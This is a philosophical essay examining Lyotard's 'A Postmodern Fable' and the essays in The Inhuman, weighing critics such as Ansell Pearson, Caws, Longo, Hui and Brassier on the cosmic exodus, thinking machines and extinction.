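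The physicist Frank Tipler went furthest, in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He expected intelligent life to colonise the cosmos and turn elementary particles into computers. These would simulate every possible history since the Big Bang, and so bring back the dead. Tipler called this final state the Omega Point and identified it with God. He thought the simulation would meet most of the traditional requirements for heaven. His scenario depends on the universe eventually collapsing, but in 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

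Like Lyotard, Tipler starts from matter and information. But his story gives people back what they have lost, promises them a future they can hope for, and includes them until the end. It is a grand narrative by Lyotard's own criteria, so a basis in physics is not enough to keep a story from being one.

### The dispute over Lyotard's own version

Keith Ansell Pearson thinks Lyotard ended up in the same position. In passages from *Viroid Life* that Woodward quotes, he complains that Lyotard "ascribes to capital a vitalism and a teleology". On this reading, Lyotard treats capital as a living thing with its own goal, and so writes the kind of grand narrative he had declared discredited. Ansell Pearson thinks that capital has no such independence, and that describing advanced technology as a continuation of natural history means accepting the system's flattering picture of itself.

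Woodward replies that Lyotard knows the picture is the system's. The earlier version opens with "The system said", so Lyotard can hardly be an unwitting accomplice, though Woodward admits that Lyotard's subtle irony contributed to the misreading.

The reply works for the fable, but Ansell Pearson was discussing "Time Today", one of the 1987 essays, and the words "The system said" come from a later text. The reply also fits badly with what Lyotard says about melancholy. He values the story for its faithfulness to the sadness of people who have lost their sense of purpose, which would be a strange reason to value the system's boast. By the time of the French essay, the story seems to express these people's feelings as well as the system's ambitions.

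Ansell Pearson's complaint also suggests that Lyotard may be giving the system strengths it doesn't have, even though it is good practice to answer an opponent's best case. Readers who accept, even for the sake of argument, that development is a cosmic process will look for resistance in art and philosophy, and may overlook strikes, taxes and elections, which have sometimes changed what companies do.

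Woodward grants that many people understand the story as a grand narrative, and it takes very little adjustment to read it that way. Entropy replaces original sin, complexity grows until it can save itself, and the departure from Earth becomes salvation from death. Ansell Pearson calls such stories "as anthropomorphic as hell", because their tellers read a human need for purpose into the universe. Woodward calls the fable "post-metanarrative" and compares it to the shadow that Nietzsche said God would cast long after his death.

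Lyotard's five points are about the story's content, but he had also defined grand narratives by their use in justifying knowledge and politics. If the head of a space company tells investors that life must leave Earth or die, he or she is using the story as a grand narrative, even if its hero is only energy. Lyotard shows that someone can tell the story without making it a grand narrative, but not that the physicists, economists and entrepreneurs who repeat it are telling it that way.

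Caws complains, more simply, that the fable contains only "straight modern science" and a bit of science fiction. He calls it Lyotard's "rather delayed discovery" of what everyone else already meant by modern science. He also notices that Lyotard seems to use the modern to legitimate the postmodern when he appeals to serious physicists and biologists.

Lyotard can answer the charge of unoriginality, since he doesn't claim to be original. The charge of borrowed prestige is harder to answer, because he does offer the scientists' interest as his excuse for telling the story. But Caws credits too much of the story to science, since astronomers can vouch only for the death of the sun. The claims about complexity and development give the story its political force, and a reader who takes the whole story as modern science will miss them.

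### Longo's earlier deadline

Caws wondered what would remain of the postmodern by 2018. The fable, at least, was still in use in May 2026, when Longo's essay appeared in *EXOCRITICISM*, a special issue of the online journal b2o that invited critics to break the rules of academic prose. Longo, a philosopher at Université Paris Cité, replaces the death of the sun with ecological collapse and the exhaustion of energy resources. "Techno-capitalism", her name for what Lyotard calls the system, has to develop the means to leave Earth before they happen.

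This changes how the system treats people. Longo argues that in the 1980s it could promise self-realisation to everyone because everyone expected growth to continue. Once people recognise that the planet has limits, they compete for a fixed supply. On digital platforms they turn themselves into brands, try to attract attention, trust and credit, and help discredit their rivals. In Longo's story, people who believe they are fighting for their own success are helping to decide who loses support, and the resources go to an artificial mind that will eventually leave without them.

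The earlier deadline gives people in the story a believable motive, because many people already act on fears about climate and energy. It also weakens the claim that nobody has a choice. People can't keep the sun alive, but they can burn less coal, so the second law of thermodynamics is no excuse for a system that prepares to leave a planet it is making uninhabitable.

Longo then sets fabulation against techno-capitalism, as a way to express possibilities that the system suppresses. In Lyotard's terms, this sets one kind of inhumanity against another. Her model is *Les Immatériaux*, an exhibition Lyotard co-curated in Paris in 1985. While preparing it, he described man as "a sort of synapse", a junction in a network rather than a master facing a world of objects. Longo thinks techno-capitalism is still too human, because its supporters imagine artificial intelligence as a single ego that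 controls everything else. She hopes people will instead come to see themselves as "wonderful bubbles" on an ocean that contains them all.

Longo supports this with quantum field theory, in which particles are excitations of underlying fields. But the theory describes a dictator's particles in the same way as a monk's, so it gives no reason to prefer cooperation to domination. Her ending also brings back much of what Lyotard removed. People suffer from a false idea of themselves, learn that they were always part of a larger whole, and have something to hope for. Longo calls her version a fable, but by Lyotard's criteria it is closer to a grand narrative than his is.

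## How the fable reworks the essays in The Inhuman

The two kinds of inhumanity that Longo contrasts come from the introduction to *L'Inhumain* (1988), a collection of talks that Lyotard gave mostly to non-specialists. Two of its chapters already contain much of the fable's plot.

### The two inhumans

Lyotard (1991) begins *The Inhuman* with two suspicions. The first is that the system is forcing human beings to become inhuman. The second is that something inhuman already lives in each person and is part of what makes them human. He insists on keeping these two kinds of inhumanity separate, and admits that he once wrongly believed the first could express the second.

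Lyotard's example is education. A kitten becomes a cat with hardly any help, but a child can't speak, stand or judge what is good for her, and adults have to teach her. Humanists tend to treat the educated adult as fully human. Lyotard thinks the helpless child can equally be called human, because nothing has yet settled what she will become. Education also never completely removes the child from the adult. Adults still have to work at conforming, and they write poems and criticise the institutions they depend on. Lyotard sees this as a trace of infancy, and that trace is his second inhuman.

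Some of the evidence has more ordinary explanations, since a man who resents his tax bill may just want to keep his money. Art is better evidence, because artists can spend years on something that nobody asked for and that they can't yet describe.

The system's inhumanity works by a simple rule: between any two things that affect each other, a third can always be inserted that regulates their relation better. Two farmers who barter eggs for wheat must each want what the other has. Money lets them trade with strangers, and a bank lets them trade against next year's harvest. Nobody has to want the whole arrangement for it to keep growing. So development has no goal, according to Lyotard, though the life of the sun limits it. He asks what politics can still be except resistance to this inhumanity, and what people can resist with except the debt they owe to their own infancy.

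### "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?"

Lyotard based this dialogue on a recorded seminar session at the University of Siegen in Germany. His preface gives no date for the session but dates the first English printing, in the journal *Discourse*, to 1987. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* dates that printing to 1988–89. The speakers are "He" and "She". Manghani takes them for an engineer and a philosopher, though "He" calls himself a layman in physics and electronics.

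In "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", the speaker called "He" begins by complaining that philosophers prefer questions they can never answer. Meanwhile the sun is ageing, like a man in his early forties who can expect to live to eighty, and when it dies the unanswered questions will go too. Philosophers reply that nobody can think of an absolute end, because to think of a limit you have to be on both sides of it. Survivors can be on both sides of an ordinary death. A widow knows that her husband has died, and a novel about nuclear war usually has a survivor who writes down what happened. But nobody will be left after the sun's death. The speaker calls this the only serious question facing humanity. The lack of a witness makes this death unusual but not urgent, and people face other serious questions, such as how to care for a sick child.

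People could ignore the problem, as Epicurus advised them to do with their own deaths. Or they could move thought into some other material, which He believes is the real aim of technical research. To make this plausible, He widens the meaning of technology to include any material system that takes in information, stores it and uses it to keep itself going. By this definition, even algae in a tide pool are technical devices. Human beings have a larger memory and a language that can describe its own rules. He compares language to software and the body to the hardware it runs on. The task is to build hardware that can run software at least as complex as human language without depending on conditions on Earth.

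He then raises the best objection to this plan himself. He admits that the programs of the day are "weaklings" beside even an untrained brain. That judgement dates from the 1980s, and by late 2026 AI systems converse fluently in ordinary language and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But He also suspects that the approach is flawed in principle, an argument He takes from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of AI. Computers process separate yes-or-no units, while people grasp vague situations as a whole and notice what matters without checking everything. Kant called something similar reflective judgement, in which the mind looks for a rule to fit a case instead of applying one it already has. He thinks this ability comes from having a body, because the mind finds its way around a problem much as the eye finds its way around a room.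 He concludes that a machine meant to do more than logic should be modelled on the body.

The point about yes-or-no units is weak, because a digital photograph of fog consists of ones and zeros and still shows the fog as blurred. Manghani observes that the description of human thought taken from Dreyfus could now describe deep learning, in which a network adjusts its internal weights after mistakes. Such a network can learn to recognise cats without being given a rule for them. The point about bodies is harder to settle, because these networks learn from pictures and sentences made by people with bodies. Their success therefore doesn't show that thought could have begun without bodies.

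She welcomes the objection and takes it further. Someone looking at a jug sees one side and expects the others, and however long they look, there is more to see. A thinking machine would have to be inside its data in the same way. Otherwise, She says, what survives the sun's death will be "a poor binarized ghost" of thought.

She argues that the machine would also have to suffer, by which She means feel the discomfort of thinking itself. A calligrapher has to empty his mind of ordinary intentions before he can find the right shape with the brush, and a writer has to give up the sentence that comes easily before finding a better one. People are comfortable with what they have already thought, so "the unthought hurts". She asks why machines would ever start thinking if they never felt this discomfort.

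One answer is that somebody can switch the machines on. People also think out of curiosity, which is often pleasant. But She has found a real gap in the plan, which gives the machine energy and memory but no reason of its own to use them. After the exodus there may be nobody left to ask it anything. She doesn't consider whether it would be right to design a machine to suffer.

Her last requirement is sexual difference. Drawing on Freud, She holds that each sex carries a trace of the other as something missing that it can never fully grasp, and that the resulting desire keeps thought going. She calls the gap a differend, Lyotard's word for a conflict that no shared rule can settle. She is unsure how deep the difference goes, and there is reason for doubt, since people can also feel incomplete because they are lonely or can't remember a name. Manghani thinks She isn't radical enough about difference,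 because a machine might have access to parts of physical reality that humans can't sense.

She accepts nearly all of his physics, and even that no human desire drives technology. But She warns that unless the machine takes this inner division with it, "the pilot at the helm of spaceship Exodus will still be entropy". She seems to mean that a mind with nothing to unsettle it would fall into repetition.

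### "Time Today" and the stored future

Lyotard gave the first version of "Time Today" as a paper in Munich in July 1987 and published a rewritten text in the journal *Critique* the following summer. "Time Today" relies on Leibniz's idea that the world consists of monads, mind-like units that each reflect the whole from one point of view. Lyotard ranks monads by memory. The lowest is a material point, which passes on whatever reaches it and keeps nothing. The highest is God, who has all of time on record, including what is still the future for everyone else, and so has nothing to learn. People are in between. The more they remember, the longer they can compare and consider before they react, and the less any event surprises them.

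Lyotard suggests that computer networks are producing a monad more complete than humanity, with a memory that belongs to nobody. If the exodus from Earth succeeds, it will save this monad and not the species that was "pregnant" with it.

But a bigger memory is not enough to predict the future. Someone who has recorded a million throws of a fair die is no better at guessing the next one. Leibniz's God can know the future because, as Kalyniuk explains in *Lyotard and the Oikos*, the concept of each individual already contains everything that will happen to it, but a data centre has no such concepts to consult.

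The other way of controlling the future that Lyotard describes is to commit it in advance, which doesn't depend on prediction. In an exchange, one person hands something over now only because the other is almost certain to pay later. A couple with a 25-year mortgage have already committed much of their future pay, and the bank charges them for the risk that something unexpected will happen. Lyotard therefore describes money as stored time. Saving it allows the system to spend more on arranging the future, especially through research, whether or not people enjoy the result. He contrasts this programme with the older project of emancipation, which left open what people would do with their freedom.

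On this hypothesis, even the desire for profit is complexification at work in human brains. The French philosopher Olivier Abel concludes that the real danger is now less entropy than a negentropic process that is out of control. This reverses the fable's conflict, because people need protection from the same process that saves complexity from the sun's death.

Near the end, Lyotard states that the hypothesis is foreign to his own thinking, which counts against Ansell Pearson's reading of "Time Today" as Lyotard's own grand narrative. But the disclaimer doesn't cover the theses that follow, where Lyotard writes that capital "is not an economic and social phenomenon" and calls it the shadow of the principle of reason, the rule that every event has a discoverable cause. So Ansell Pearson still has a point when he complains that Lyotard makes capital too independent of what people do.

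Lyotard locates resistance in thinking, by which he means being ready for something one isn't prepared to think. He mentions free association in psychoanalysis, and the Jewish tradition of reading a verse of the Torah as a message that no interpretation exhausts. He doesn't expect such thinking to stop the great monad from growing.

### The political cost in "Oikos"

Lyotard's warning that a standard of efficiency could justify eliminating the Third World is also in "Time Today". "Oikos", in *Political Writings*, discusses in more detail how rich and poor countries are connected. Its title is Greek for "household" and the root of "ecology".

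He argues there against the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a system that maintains itself by selecting a little information from a chaotic environment and leaving outside whatever it can't treat as communication. On Kalyniuk's reading, Lyotard objects that much of this supposed outside consists of other people. Rich countries get better at handling complex information at the expense of poor ones, and mistake the disorder they cause there for a fact of nature. Kalyniuk compares affluent Westerners and child labourers to a broken family in which the parents use their children as household tools.

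A refrigerator would stop working if it had nowhere to put its heat. If rich countries depend on poor ones in a similar way, efficiency gives them a reason to keep poor countries poor rather than eliminate them. Entropy is only a metaphor here, but cheap labour is a familiar example of such dependence. Lyotard's account of dependence fits people whose work the system still uses, while those it no longer needs are the ones his warning about elimination fits.

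Lyotard wants an ecology based on listening to those the system has shut away, and he names women, children and animals. Kalyniuk adds that such a list can't really name what the system has shut away, so listening has to replace naming.

### What changes in the fable

| | "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?" | "Time Today" | "A Postmodern Fable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | He and She, who want different things from the machine | Lyotard, with a hypothesis that he later disowns | An unnamed narrator, with Lyotard as commentator |
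| What must survive | Thought | The most complete monad | A highly complex system, at present the brain |
| What the survivor must be able to do | Think without Earth and, for Her, also suffer and desire | Store more and more of time | Run on the energy available in the cosmos |
| Place of AI | The main practical problem | Computers as a growing memory | In the background, among ways to replace the body |
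| Where resistance lies | In suffering and sexual difference | In thinking that stays open to events | In making up stories and reflecting on this one |

"Oikos" also discusses the people who lose out because of the process. The fable mostly presents the losers as forms of organisation, such as rigid societies that liberal democracies outperform, which makes it easy to forget the people who lived in them.

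Much of the fable's material already appears in two essays in *The Inhuman* (1988), "Can Thought Go On without a Body?" and "Time Today". The first is a dialogue in which one speaker, He, goes from algae to language in a paragraph. Both essays list research that supposedly serves the exodus. His list includes dietetics and the one in "Time Today" includes sport, which explains two of the odder items in the fable. Lyotard adds a full history, with a contest between forms of society, and a commentary on what kind of story he is telling. The dialogue needed less commentary because the other speaker, She, replies to Him.

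The fable leaves out the female speaker of "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", and the story is colder without her. Nobody in it insists that the traveller should be able to suffer or desire, so a reader can take the escape for a success. A little of her argument returns in the commentary, where the "emptiness" that Lyotard thinks storytelling needs resembles the emptiness of the calligrapher's mind. But for a machine, having a writer's free time is a much weaker requirement than being able to suffer.

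The fable also removes the problem that troubled Him most, that nobody would be left to know the sun had died. Its narrator is apparently still talking when the sun is about to explode, so something can still use language at that point.

### Hui and Brassier on the exodus

The philosopher Yuk Hui objects to the aim of the exodus. In a passage from *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) that Manghani quotes, Hui calls the search for bodiless thought "a negative organology, or an extreme humanism". By organology he means an account of how living beings and their tools belong together. The search is negative because it gives up the living side entirely, and humanist because it treats human thinking as so precious that it must outlast everything else about human beings. Hui would rather have many different technical systems, so that no single one sets the direction for the others.

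The criticism applies well to Him, since He wants to save "our software or its equivalent". She avoids part of it by demanding something like a body. The criticism applies less well to the fable, because the fable's hero is energy and any sufficiently complex successor will do.

Ray Brassier doubts that the exodus can save anything for long. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), as Woodward explains, his target is what the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux calls correlationism, the view that we can never know reality apart from its relation to thought. Meillassoux had asked its defenders whether the Earth really formed 4.56 billion years ago, before there was any thought. Brassier considers this too weak, because they can reply that the distant past is still a past for us, who think about it now. He therefore turns to the future:

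1. The sun's death will end thought on Earth. If thought escapes, it will still end when the universe runs down and can no longer support any complex structure.
2. Nobody will be there to think about reality after that, so reality does not depend on thought.
3. Thought is therefore a perishable thing among others, and not the condition for everything else.
4. Since its extinction is certain, this is true of thought now. In that sense, everything is already dead.

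Brassier puts the end a trillion trillion trillion years away, which Woodward's text also gives as 10 to the power of 1,728. The correct exponent is 36, and the error seems to come from multiplying three twelves instead of adding them. The argument depends on the cosmology being right, but not on this figure.

The last step goes beyond what the others support. Thought can be perishable without being dead already, just as a candle that will burn out tonight is still alight this morning. Brassier can reply that he means only that thought has no special standing, but then "already dead" just restates the third step more dramatically. Brassier finds support in the dialogue, where the speaker called He says that "everything's dead already" if thought dies out with the sun. But the speaker says this to persuade philosophers to help prevent that outcome, which would make no sense if it were already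 too late.

The second step is also open to doubt, because if a correlationist can call the Earth's formation a past for us, he can call extinction a future for us. Brassier answers that extinction can't be placed in a sequence of dates like this, because it turns thought itself into an object, yet he gives it a date. His argument works better against people who assume there will always be someone to think, since extinction, unlike an ordinary death, leaves no one to think about it.

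Brassier also uses Freud to explain why anyone would want to think about extinction. Freud suggested that people relive a shock in dreams because they were unprepared for it and are trying to master it afterwards. For Brassier, extinction is such a shock, and philosophy is the attempt to come to terms with it. That may explain why the subject grips people, but it adds no evidence for the conclusion.

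Brassier welcomes the loss of meaning as a gain in understanding. Woodward replies on Lyotard's behalf that meaning and existence cannot be measured by the same standard. For example, a doctor can tell a family that a patient has three months to live, but the family cannot learn from any medical fact whether those months are worth having. On this view, Brassier treats the pursuit of knowledge, which is one use of reason, as if it could decide questions that belong to ethics or art.

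This blocks the inference from extinction to meaninglessness, but it doesn't affect Brassier's claim about reality. It also can't mean that facts never matter to meaning, since someone who plants an oak for her grandchildren has reason to care whether she will have any. Woodward accepts this, and wants people to think about facts and meaning together without a rule for converting one into the other. Following Lyotard, he calls this "judgment". The woman can reasonably decide that an oak that lives for three hundred years is worth planting even though the planet won't last forever.
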